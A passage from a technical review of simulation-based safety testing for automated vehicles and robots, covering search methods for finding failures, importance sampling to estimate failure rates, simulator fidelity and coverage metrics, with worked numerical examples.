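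However, their method lacks much of what makes AST distinctive. Instead of using a probability model learned from real ships, it penalizes abrupt changes of course and rewards heading towards an interception. It therefore finds collisions in which the other ships steer smoothly, but these are not necessarily probable. The search was also good at exploiting a weakness that the researchers already knew about, which was that the collision-avoidance system dealt with other ships one at a time.

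### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts with a population of random scenarios, scores them, and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. *AmbieGen* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) describes an open-source tool that generates scenarios this way for mobile robots and lane-keeping cars.

AmbieGen represents a scenario as a table of numbers, with one column for each part of the environment, such as a stretch of road. To make a new scenario, the tool joins part of one table to part of another. It may then swap two columns or change a single value, such as the length of a straight. It scores a road by how far the car strays from the centre of its lane, and a room by the length of the path the robot must take to its goal. It needs only a way to run a model of the software and a score for the result, not information about how the software works.

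A search that selects only for difficulty can fill its population with near-copies of one scenario. AmbieGen therefore also scores each scenario on novelty, which is how much it differs from the five that score highest for difficulty. The user gets a set of scenarios, typically 30, that are both difficult and varied.

In tests on a wheeled robot, AmbieGen found an average of nine failures in two hours, while random search found two. In some of these failures, the robot got stuck and never reached its goal. On the lane-keeping system, AmbieGen found 14 failures and random search found nine. Frenetic, a rival tool, also found about 14. AmbieGen's smaller advantage over random search makes sense, since random search does quite well when failures are common.

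Later tools have improved on AmbieGen. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that one of them, RIGAA, found more failures in the vehicle tests. Industry has also tried the approach. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a tool that moves, resizes and rotates obstacles until a robot's navigation fails, and includes a survey of eight engineers at the robot maker ANYbotics.

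Other algorithms build variety into the search itself. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses one called MAP-Elites, which explores the whole range of scenario features instead of closing in on a single best scenario.

### Bayesian optimisation

Evolutionary search can require many simulation runs. AmbieGen's example settings use 150 scenarios per generation for 200 generations, or about 30,000 evaluations. *Bayesian optimisation* suits slow simulators. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the score of every untried combination of values and how uncertain each prediction is. The next run tries a combination where the model either predicts trouble or is very uncertain. The method needs a range for each parameter and a score for each run. It returns the worst scenarios it has found and the fitted model, which can also be used to predict where other failures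 might be.

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that steers a car round a vehicle ahead. They varied the speeds of the two vehicles and the initial gap between them. They first ran all 1,331 combinations in a grid and found 108 failures of two types, in which the car left the road or the planner could not find a valid path. They then repeated the search with Bayesian optimisation, starting from 15 widely spread runs. With balanced settings, it needed fewer than 100 runs on average to find an example of each type.

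This comparison overstates the saving in runs, because the grid search ran every combination while Bayesian optimisation stopped once it had found both types of failure. The rarer type occurred in 52 of the 1,331 combinations, about 4%, so random sampling would find it after about 26 runs on average. In a second test, with six parameters, one search took 472 runs to find a type of failure that random sampling would find after about 28. The study therefore doesn't show that Bayesian optimisation beats random sampling on this planner. Bayesian optimisation should have a clearer advantage when failures are much rarer, as they were in ACAS X.

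The study is better evidence on how a search can get stuck. Two greedier versions, which put more weight on improving the best score so far, missed one type of failure, the first in five of its ten repeats and the second in two. Awasthi and colleagues got steadier results in the six-parameter test by alternating between two scores, one for each type of failure. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) also treats variety as part of the optimisation problem, so that the search returns several distinct dangerous scenarios.

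### Adversarial agents

Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation usually fix the scenario before the run begins, whereas an *adversarial agent* reacts during the run. One example is a simulated driver trained by reinforcement learning to make the car under test crash. The driver needs to observe the positions and speeds of both vehicles and practise against the car's software many times, but it does not need to see inside that software. The tester gets a driver that can provoke failures, along with recordings of those it has provoked.

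The obvious objection is that anyone can cause a crash by swerving into another car. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, therefore reward the adversary only for crashes that the car under test could have avoided. Their filter checks whether the adversary left a safe distance when it cut in or braked. It also rejects crashes in which the adversary accelerates into the car from behind. If the car is travelling at *v* metres per second and the adversary ahead of it at *u*, the safe distance in metres is

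(*v*² − *u*²)/10 + 0.2*v* + 5

This assumes that both vehicles can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the car takes 0.2 seconds to react. When both vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second), the distance is 10 metres. With the 1.15-second reaction time of the "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation 157, it would be about 34 metres. The filter may therefore keep some crashes that a good human driver could not have avoided. Whether these count as faults depends on how fast the system should react.

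Humeniuk and colleagues tested two simple driving programs on a simulated two-lane highway. An adversary rewarded for every crash found fewer valid failures than an evolutionary search. Once they built the filter into its reward, the adversary found more than the evolutionary search. They then added a second stage, an evolutionary search that changed the vehicles' starting positions, lanes and speeds and replayed the adversary's recorded moves. For the same number of tests, the two stages together found 60–70% more valid failures than the adversary alone.

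Many of these failures were similar. After removing near-duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues had roughly 200 failures for each program. They described each one as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a crash, and grouped similar sequences, which left about 12 patterns. When they replaced the evolutionary search in the second stage with random sampling, they found fewer failures but not significantly fewer patterns. The patterns are probably more useful than the number of failures to an engineer deciding what to fix. The driving programs and the two-dimensional simulator were basic, so the results are informative about search methods but not about real cars.

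Another drawback, according to Awasthi and colleagues, is that an adversary has to be retrained whenever the software under test changes, which happens constantly during development. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, since Sitorus and colleagues' ship-steering algorithm also worked against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

### Fault injection

Unlike the methods so far, which mostly change the robot's surroundings, *fault injection* breaks part of the robot on purpose. An engineer might insert a small program between the camera and the planner that drops, freezes or delays images, then check whether the robot detects the fault and stops safely. This is a direct way to test the failure scenarios that the European Commission requires.

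Fault injection requires more knowledge of the robot's internals than the other methods, because the engineer has to know which signals pass between components and be able to interfere with them. It shows which faults the robot can tolerate and for how long. The TurtleBot tests with missing and noisy laser data were a simple example, but their 17% failure rate includes any failures that would have happened with perfect data. A fair test would run each scenario with and without the fault.

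Engineers can also search for damaging faults. The survey *Generating Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes AdvSim, which alters the paths of other vehicles and the laser signals the car receives.

AST can treat a lost image as one more disturbance, but it can underestimate the probability of losing several in a row. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and loses 1% of them. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing five particular images in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so AST would rank a half-second blackout as practically impossible. But a loose connector can cause all five losses. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, so a tester would have to include the connector's state in the simulation.

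### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search can also exploit mistakes in the simulator. If a bug lets a simulated van slide sideways, an adversary may learn to slide it into the robot. Random tests might hit the same bug occasionally, but a search that finds it will keep returning to it because the resulting collisions score highly.

One remedy is to limit what the search can do. For example, Sitorus and colleagues limit turns to 30 degrees, and AmbieGen sets a range of allowed values for each parameter. These limits exclude impossible behaviour only if someone has thought of it.

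Testers can also replay the failures in a better simulator. AmbieGen searches with a simplified model and then runs the resulting scenarios in a full simulator, where testers can discard false alarms. This takes less computation than searching entirely in the full simulator, but it can't recover failures that the simplified model never produced. A crude simulator can still be worth using for a first pass. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which even low-fidelity simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software.

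### Why a list of failures is not a failure rate

As with other deliberately hard tests, the share of searches that find a failure is not the failure rate to expect in service. For ACAS X, AST found near mid-air collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it searched, while the rate was about 0.02% in random simulations of a later prototype. The share AST finds also rises with computing time.

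Adding up the probabilities of the failures found gives only a minimum for the total probability of failure, because the search may have missed other paths to a crash. In the pedestrian example, the two paths give a minimum of about 0.00046. A simulator with continuous values, such as wind speeds, doesn't provide even this minimum, because a single exact path has a probability density rather than a probability. Lee and colleagues use these densities only to compare paths.

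A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. In the 82 encounters where AST found no near mid-air collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one. Sitorus and colleagues therefore treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from finding failures. *Importance sampling* can estimate this probability from deliberately difficult tests, but it has to correct for how much more often each event occurs in the tests than in normal operation.

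## What do test results say about how often a robot will fail?

Stress tests show that a robot can fail, but not how often it will. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses the terms *microscopic risk* for the risk in a single scenario and *macroscopic risk* for the overall risk in service.

### Exposure

*Exposure* is how often a situation occurs in service. Zhao and colleagues include it in a measure they call the *probability of failure per scenario*, the chance that the robot fails in a scenario picked at random from those it will meet in service. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or anything else the assessor wants to count.

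Suppose that engineers divide the ODD into *n* types of scenario. If type *i* makes up a share *eᵢ* of all encounters, and the robot fails in a fraction *fᵢ* of them, the probability of failure per scenario is

*θ* = *e*₁*f*₁ + *e*₂*f*₂ + … + *eₙfₙ*

Here are some invented figures for the shuttle bus:

| Scenario type | Exposure | Failure probability | Contribution to *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 0.9 | 1 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
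| Pedestrian crosses in plain view | 0.0999 | 10 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.0001 | 2% | 2.0 in a million |

The total is 3.9 in a million. The third type accounts for only one encounter in 10,000 but half the risk. A tester who ran all three types equally often and averaged the results would get a failure rate of about 0.67%, about 1,700 times too high.

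To calculate a rate per hour, engineers also need to know how many scenarios the shuttle meets in an hour, which depends on how they divide continuous driving into scenarios. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a rate per trip would be better. The sum treats all failures alike. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) also multiply each term by the consequences of the crash, such as the severity of the injuries.

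### Importance sampling

A tester could estimate *θ* by sampling scenarios as they occur in service, but the shuttle would fail in only about one in 256,000 of them. With importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in service, then corrects the estimate for this.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of meeting the concrete scenario *x* in service, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the robot fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

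*θ* = Σ *p*(*x*) *F*(*x*)

Now suppose that the tester picks scenarios with different probabilities, *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

*θ* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average result of the tester's own runs, with each result multiplied by a weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). After *n* runs, the estimate is therefore

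*θ* ≈ (1/*n*) × [*w*(*x*₁)*F*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*xₙ*)*F*(*xₙ*)]

If the tester runs a scenario 100 times as often as it occurs in real use, each result gets a weight of 1/100. If the tester's method can never select a scenario in which the robot could fail, the estimated failure rate will leave that scenario out.

Take a dangerous condition, such as low sun on a wet road, that occurs in 1 in 10,000 scenarios in service. The tester simulates it in half of 1,000 runs. The robot fails 40 times, always under this condition. The weight of each failure is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so

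*θ* ≈ 0.04 × 0.0002 = 0.000008

or 8 in a million. Without importance sampling, it would take about five million runs to see 40 failures.

But suppose the condition really occurs in 1 in 1,000 scenarios. The weight is then 0.002 and the estimate is 80 in a million. A tenfold error in the assumed frequency gives a tenfold error in the result, and no one could detect it from the 1,000 runs. The margin of error from chance is only about 30% either way. More runs would shrink that margin but would not correct the assumed frequency.

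The 500 runs without the condition are also a weak point. Each has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would have added 0.002 to the estimate, which is 250 times the actual result. Even with no failures, 500 runs can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure probability of up to 0.6% in ordinary conditions. The estimate of 8 in a million therefore covers only failures that occur under this condition. Applying it to all failures would require other evidence that the robot is reliable the rest of the time.

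### Training traffic to be dangerous

In real traffic, danger usually comes from a series of moves by several drivers, so the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all those moves. When a run contains hundreds of altered moves, the weights vary so much that a few runs can largely determine the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by altering as few moves as possible (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023).

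The simulated drivers normally behave like drivers recorded in Michigan. At dangerous moments, the software picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and raises the probability that it makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets the size of the increase. Its reward during training increased as the estimate of the crash rate became more precise.

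Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly on such problems because almost all driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing from it. Feng and colleagues call their method "dense" because it removes the uneventful moments and joins up the rest. In their highway experiments, it removed at least 99.7% of the time steps.

The first test put a simulated car on 400 metres of two-lane highway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic but about 91,000 in the trained traffic, some 2,100 times fewer. On other highway layouts and a German roundabout, the trained traffic reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of between about 900 and 2,400.

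Feng and colleagues then drove a real car, running the open-source driving system Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. It took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. The paper's claim that the method can be 100,000 times faster comes from this comparison. However, they used simpler models of driver behaviour for the track tests, so this figure isn't comparable with the one from simulation. Both figures count only test runs, not the work of training the network.

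Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that the trained traffic gives the same crash rate, on average, as their ordinary simulated traffic. If the ordinary simulated drivers cut in too rarely, the faster method will reproduce that mistake. They varied only the road layout and the movements of vehicles, so the crash rates don't cover fog or snow.

#### What followed

Several of the same researchers have since tried to make the ordinary traffic more realistic. Recordings contain too few crashes to show how crashes happen, so *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds human error by making each simulated driver occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle for a short time. The researchers adjusted how likely these errors were until the mix of crashes resembled real crash statistics.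 They assumed that crashes increase in proportion to errors, which they accept is true only for small changes, so they adjusted the probabilities in several rounds.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had already tuned the simulated drivers' errors to crash statistics, so the close match is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be. Agreement on crashes between human drivers also doesn't show that the simulated drivers would react realistically to a driverless car.

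Liu and colleagues then ran a newer version of Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. They estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They gave the software the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out crashes that perception errors would cause. Even if flaws in the traffic model made the estimate ten times too high, the software would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver. An error of that size could, however, decide whether a car that is about as safe as a human driver passes the test.

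*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of adaptive stress testing, a search method, on a commercial self-driving truck system. The method found failures that random sampling had missed.

### Does looking for trouble make the robot safer?

Liu and colleagues' laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a small roundabout, and Autoware's developers fixed it. Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to show when designed scenarios find more faults like this than ordinary driving does.

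Their model has a single fault, which makes the car fail in a fraction *q* of the scenarios it meets in service. If a test exposes the fault, the developer repairs it completely. Suppose that the developer runs *t* scenarios sampled from ordinary driving. The chance that all of them miss the fault is (1 − *q*)^*t*, so the expected probability of failure afterwards is

*q*(1 − *q*)^*t*

With designed scenarios, the developer runs *tᵢ* tests of each type *i*, and each test has a probability *dᵢ* of exposing the fault. The expected probability of failure is then

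*q*(1 − *d*₁)^*t*₁ × (1 − *d*₂)^*t*₂ × … × (1 − *dₙ*)^*tₙ*

If every type of scenario exposes the fault with the same probability *d*, as might happen with a fault in the camera software, designed scenarios do better only if *d* is greater than *q*.

If the fault affects only one type of scenario, the result depends on how common that type is. For example, a fault might cause a failure in 1 in 100,000 scenarios in service. The developer can run 10,000 tests and splits them equally among 100 types of scenario, so each type gets 100. Within each type, the tests are a random sample of what happens in service.

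| Share of driving made up by the faulty type | Chance that ordinary driving exposes the fault | Chance that designed scenarios expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 1% |

Designed scenarios work better than ordinary driving when the type of situation the robot handles badly is rare, because they test it far more often. If that type is common, they devote too little of the testing to it.

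The developer can't use the model to choose a method without knowing in advance where the fault is. The model also assumes that repairs never introduce new faults, and a good search within each type could do much better than the random sample in the table. But the model shows why the number of repaired faults is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Repairing ten of those faults improves reliability less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

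### When to stop testing

Finishing every planned scenario doesn't show how much risk remains. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much *residual risk*, the risk left after testing and repair, the assessor is willing to accept. If the limit is one failure in 100,000 scenarios, the tester needs about 300,000 randomly sampled scenarios without a failure for 95% confidence, according to the formula for crash-free miles. With importance sampling, the tester can stop once the margin of error is small enough, as Feng and colleagues did at 30%.

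Liu and colleagues used another rule in a separate test of 14 driving skills. They assumed that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and that fewer cases count as similar when the case is hard. They then generated enough cases to reach a calculated confidence of 95%, which for cut-ins took only 36 cases, each run three times. This confidence depends heavily on the assumption that no failures lie close to a passed case. Even for a single case, three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63%.

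When a robot is repaired during testing, assessors must decide how much the earlier results still count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a car stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. They used *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states a few beliefs and calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. They have not yet extended the method to software updates.

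### Comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road

An estimate from simulation is useful only if the robot fails about as often in the simulator as it does in reality. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of this agreement called *Risk Estimation Fidelity* (REF). Let *θ*ₛ be the failure probability estimated from simulated scenarios and *θ*ᵣ the one estimated from real scenarios. The simulator meets the standard if

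P(|*θ*ₛ − *θ*ᵣ| < *ε*) > 1 − *α*

where *ε* is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − *α* is the required confidence.

They illustrate it with invented numbers for near misses. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4%. The developer wants 95% confidence that the simulator's estimate is within two percentage points of this. The first 2,000 simulated scenarios produce 45 near misses, or 2.25%. The difference is 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, and a normal distribution with those values gives an 83% probability of agreement. The simulator therefore fails, and the developer tries twice more:

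| Simulated scenarios | Near misses | Rate | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000, with an improved simulator | 58 | 2.90% | just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes. The developer then runs 50,000 scenarios in it and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

That interval describes the failure rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a real failure rate anywhere between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and 50,000 simulated ones can't narrow that range unless there are other reasons to trust the simulator. The developer also checked the improved simulator against the same 500 road scenarios. Engineers who keep adjusting a simulator until it matches one small sample may be fitting it to random variation in that sample, so a fresh sample would be a fairer test.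 Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the check as data comes in after release.

REF has a more serious problem with rare failures. A good car will probably have no crashes in 500 road scenarios. It will also have none in a simulator where crashes are impossible, so the two estimates will agree perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample will usually contain no failures, and that two similar rates can come from quite different failures. If a simulator fails the check, either it or the road sample needs attention. Passing is much weaker evidence, and Zhao and colleagues would combine it with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how its developers built it.

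### The weakest numbers in the calculation

The strongest objection to all these estimates is that they depend most on the numbers that developers know least well. A developer can measure the failure probability in a simulated scenario as precisely as the computing budget allows. But exposure and the behaviour of other road users have to be estimated from observation, and the dangerous events that contribute most to the risk have been observed least.

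In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) described each of 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German motorways by four numbers: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how fast the car cutting in moved sideways. They used two standard statistical methods to estimate how likely every combination of these numbers was. One puts a small hump of probability around each recorded cut-in and adds up the humps. The other trains a neural network to stretch a bell curve into the shape of the data.

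De Gelder and colleagues simulated the same driver model with both sets of probabilities. One gave a collision probability about 40 times as high as the other, even though cut-ins are a common manoeuvre with thousands of recorded examples. Collisions happened only in extreme cut-ins, where there was little data and the two methods extrapolated differently. The neural network fitted the data better overall, but no better at the extremes. They say nobody knows the true value, so they couldn't tell which estimate was closer.

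Exposure also depends on the robot. A car that stays out of other drivers' blind spots will face fewer sudden cut-ins, as Liu and colleagues point out, so figures from human driving may not apply to it. New roads and roadworks also change exposure over time. The records may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider logs that record a safety monitor's mistakes but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

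One response is to collect and share more data. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a European project that lets users search several organisations' scenario databases from one place. Estimating how often robots encounter a situation requires continuous recordings, because a database of crashes doesn't show how often similar situations ended safely. Another response is to report the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the mix of weather and roads in a set of tests with the mix expected in service, and gives the result as a range because the real mix is uncertain.

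A quicker check is to recalculate the result with different exposures, which needs no new simulation because the developer applies the weights after the runs. In the example with low sun on a wet road, the robot failed in 8% of the runs with that condition. If the limit is one failure in 100,000 scenarios, the robot meets it as long as the condition occurs in no more than 1 in 8,000. The assumed frequency of 1 in 10,000 is close to that maximum, so the developer would need to know the frequency quite accurately before relying on the result. If the robot had failed in only 0.1% of those runs, the condition could occur in as many as 1 in 100 scenarios, and a rough estimate of its frequency would be enough.

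Developers can also release the robot in stages and correct their estimates of how often it will fail as they go. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work in which a cautious early deployment limits the risk, and safe operation gradually justifies stronger safety claims. Like the mileage calculation, this approach works much better for minor crashes than for deaths.

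## How is coverage measured, and when is it enough?

*Coverage* is the share of a defined space that the tests have exercised, so measuring it requires a denominator, such as a list of conditions or a grid of values. A developer that reports ten million simulated miles or 50,000 test cases has described the amount of testing but not its range, since all 50,000 cases could be cut-ins on a dry motorway.

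*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measures in use and repeats two requirements from Alexander, Hawkins and Rae's 2015 work on testing robots. A coverage measure should be a percentage, and testers should be able to reach 100% in practice. The number of miles fails the first requirement because it has no maximum, and so does the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

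The drawback of the second requirement is that testers can reach 100% coverage only of a scenario space that someone has defined beforehand, and they can raise the percentage by defining a smaller one.

The shuttle bus shows how much depends on the denominator. In the invented figures for its failure rate, it met three types of scenario. Suppose that the engineers test the two common types and leave out the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van:

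| Denominator | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Types of scenario | 67% |
| Encounters in service | 99.99% |
| Total probability of failure | 49% |

All three figures are correct, and the second is the most flattering. The third matters most for safety, but the engineers can't calculate it until they know how often the shuttle fails in the situation they left out.

### Grids of values

The simplest way to measure coverage of a single logical scenario is to divide its parameter ranges into a grid and calculate the share of combinations that the simulator has run. In the scenario with the pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, steps of 10 km/h for the car and 1 km/h for the pedestrian give 6 × 5 = 30 combinations.

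A grid makes untested regions easy to find, but it can miss any failure narrower than a step. If the braking software switches between two modes at 45 km/h and works badly between 43 and 47, the car passes the tests at 40 and 50, and coverage is still 100%. A finer grid helps, but the number of runs grows quickly. With 11 values for each of three parameters, as in Awasthi and colleagues' test of a planner, a full grid takes 1,331 runs. With six parameters, it would take about 1.8 million.

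One way to avoid this growth is to score each parameter separately. De Gelder and colleagues describe a method that divides the ODD into logical scenarios and scores each continuous parameter this way. On the 1,331-run grid, 11 runs would then be enough for 100% coverage: one with the lowest value of every parameter, one with the second-lowest, and so on. Those 11 runs are 0.8% of the combinations, and none of them pairs a high speed with a small gap, the combination most engineers would check first.

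Another method, from Glasmacher and others, draws a small region around each scenario and adds up the space that the regions fill. It divides this total by the space that could be filled, estimated from how the total grows as scenarios are added. The method works for recorded scenarios, which never line up with a grid. However, de Gelder and colleagues point out that its growth curve reaches 100% only with infinite data, so the method fails Alexander's second requirement.

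### Combinations of conditions

*Combinatorial coverage* measures how many combinations of conditions the tests contain. Suppose that engineers describe the shuttle's surroundings with ten factors, such as weather, light and the type of road user ahead, and give each factor four values. There are

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

combinations. At a minute each, one computer would take two years to run them all.

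*Pairwise testing* aims only to include every pair of values from different factors at least once. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so at least 720/45 = 16 runs are needed. Software can find a set of a few dozen runs that covers all 720 pairs.

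Random choice is less efficient. Any given pair has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in a random run, so after *n* runs the expected number of missing pairs is

720 × (15/16)^*n*

After 30 random runs, about 104 pairs are still missing, and it takes 102 runs to bring the expected number missing below one. The software does better because it picks each run to include as many missing pairs as possible.

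If a wet road and low sun together always blind the camera, a pairwise set is certain to include the failure. It may miss failures that require three or more conditions. The ten factors have 7,680 combinations of three values, and 30 runs can cover at most 3,600 of them, or 47%. For combinations of four values, the maximum is 12%. A pairwise set could easily leave out the shuttle's failure scenario, which requires four conditions: heavy rain, a pedestrian behind a van, a car close behind and a broken laser scanner. Testers can cover all combinations of three values, but that takes at least 64 runs and usually many more.

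The guarantee also assumes that the pair causes a failure every time. In a set of 30 runs, each pair appears about twice on average. If the camera fails on only one wet, sunny run in ten, two runs have a 19% chance of revealing it. Pairwise sets can also miss failures that depend on the order of events or on a value between the four chosen ones.

Some pairs are impossible, such as falling snow at 30°C, and engineers have to exclude them by hand. It's worth having a second person check those exclusions, because a mistaken one removes a real situation from both the tests and the denominator while the coverage figure stays at 100%.

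### Situations, conditions and skills

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed *situation coverage*. Testers list the situations a robot could meet and count how many they have staged, instead of measuring how much of the robot's code has run. SCALOFT, a 2025 testing approach, applies this to a drone flying in a mine.

In an invented example, engineers test a drone in three tunnel widths, three levels of dust and four kinds of obstacle, which make 36 situations. If they have tested all but the four that combine the narrowest tunnel with the thickest dust, coverage is 89%. The list of missing situations is more useful than the percentage because it shows the engineers which tests to run next. But a situation counts as covered even if the drone crashes in it, and a hazard that nobody listed, such as dripping water, does not lower the score.

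*ODD coverage* applies the same idea to the conditions in which the robot is designed to work. In one version, engineers label each scenario with tags such as "rain" or "roundabout", which can come from the international standard ISO 34504, and check that every relevant tag appears. This check quickly exposes omissions, but it is easy to satisfy, since a single test in drizzle covers "rain".

A second version of coverage, which de Gelder and colleagues also describe, is the share of recorded driving that the scenarios account for. If six minutes of an hour's recording belong to no scenario in the collection, coverage by time is 90%. A similar measure counts the relevant road users that the scenarios include, and a third checks whether the scenarios include each road user at the moments when that user is relevant. Engineers can search the six uncovered minutes for a type of scenario they forgot,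 but these measures can't reveal anything that the cameras never recorded.

Testers can also count how many of the skills required by its ODD a robot has demonstrated. In Ciuffo and colleagues' example, a vehicle that uses junctions without traffic lights may need to turn across oncoming traffic, while one that stays on motorways may not. Skill coverage would show that a shuttle has never had to reverse, but not that it can yield to pedestrians only by day. With five skills and four lighting conditions, five runs can include every skill and every condition while covering only a quarter of the 20 pairings.

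Coverage can also be measured inside the software. *Code coverage* is the share of the program that has run during testing. It is informative for ordinary code but much less so for a neural network, which runs nearly the same calculations on every image. For neural networks, testers can instead measure *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's units that the tests have activated. This can show that no test has activated part of the network, but an activated unit may still contribute to a wrong answer.

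For planners with explicit rules and adjustable settings, researchers have proposed *parameter coverage*. A scenario covers a setting if changing that setting by a given amount changes the simulation's result. If the shuttle's minimum following distance could double without changing any test result, no test covers it. The method requires access to the settings and at least one extra run for each, and it doesn't apply to software without such settings.

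### What the SUNRISE metrics add

SUNRISE, a European research project, developed a framework for assessing automated vehicles with scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues group the metrics for this framework into six types, one of which is coverage. The examples below, all for the shuttle, show how a set of tests can have high coverage and still be poor.

| Metric | What it measures | A weakness that coverage can hide |
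|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a description contains everything needed to run and judge the scenario | "Night" scenarios don't specify the street lighting |
| Criticality | How dangerous the scenario is | Every pedestrian crosses with 60 metres to spare |
| Coverage | How much of the ODD the scenarios address | |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ from each other | Most of the scenarios are near-copies |
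| Exposure | How likely the vehicle is to meet the scenario | Common situations get one test each |
| Complexity | How challenging the scenario is for the driver or the system | Only one other road user ever appears |

None of the other five is simple to measure either. A program can check that a file follows the OpenSCENARIO format, but a correctly formatted file can still describe two cars driving through each other. De Gelder and colleagues found no universally accepted definition of complexity. One formula, designed for human drivers, adds the number of actions a task requires to the number of ways of doing it, then multiplies the sum by the number of things competing for attention.

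The measured diversity of a set of scenarios depends on how they are compared. Comparing parameter values takes little computing, but it treats two cut-ins with gaps of 18 and 20 metres as almost identical even if the shuttle can avoid only one of them. Comparing the paths of all the vehicles captures more of the interaction, but it takes more computing and can give weight to movements long before the danger. A third approach compares features chosen by experts, such as how often other vehicles occupy each of eight areas around the car. This can focus the comparison on what matters for safety if the experts choose the features well.

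Exposure bears more directly on coverage because it can help decide where the scenario space ends. UN Regulation 157 requires a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Nakamura and others fitted a statistical distribution to each parameter of a cut-in, assumed that the parameters were independent, and treated the range containing 99% of the distribution as reasonably foreseeable. One later method dropped the assumption of independence, and another modelled the extreme values separately.

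The last 1% matters for a large fleet. If each car meets one cut-in an hour, 1,000 cars together meet ten an hour that fall outside the range. Data on these cut-ins are also the scarcest, which is why the two estimates of collision risk in German cut-ins were so far apart.

### Situations nobody has seen yet

All of these measures take the scenario space as given, but it may be incomplete. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken down, divides scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Hodge and colleagues explain that validation under the standard concentrates on scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

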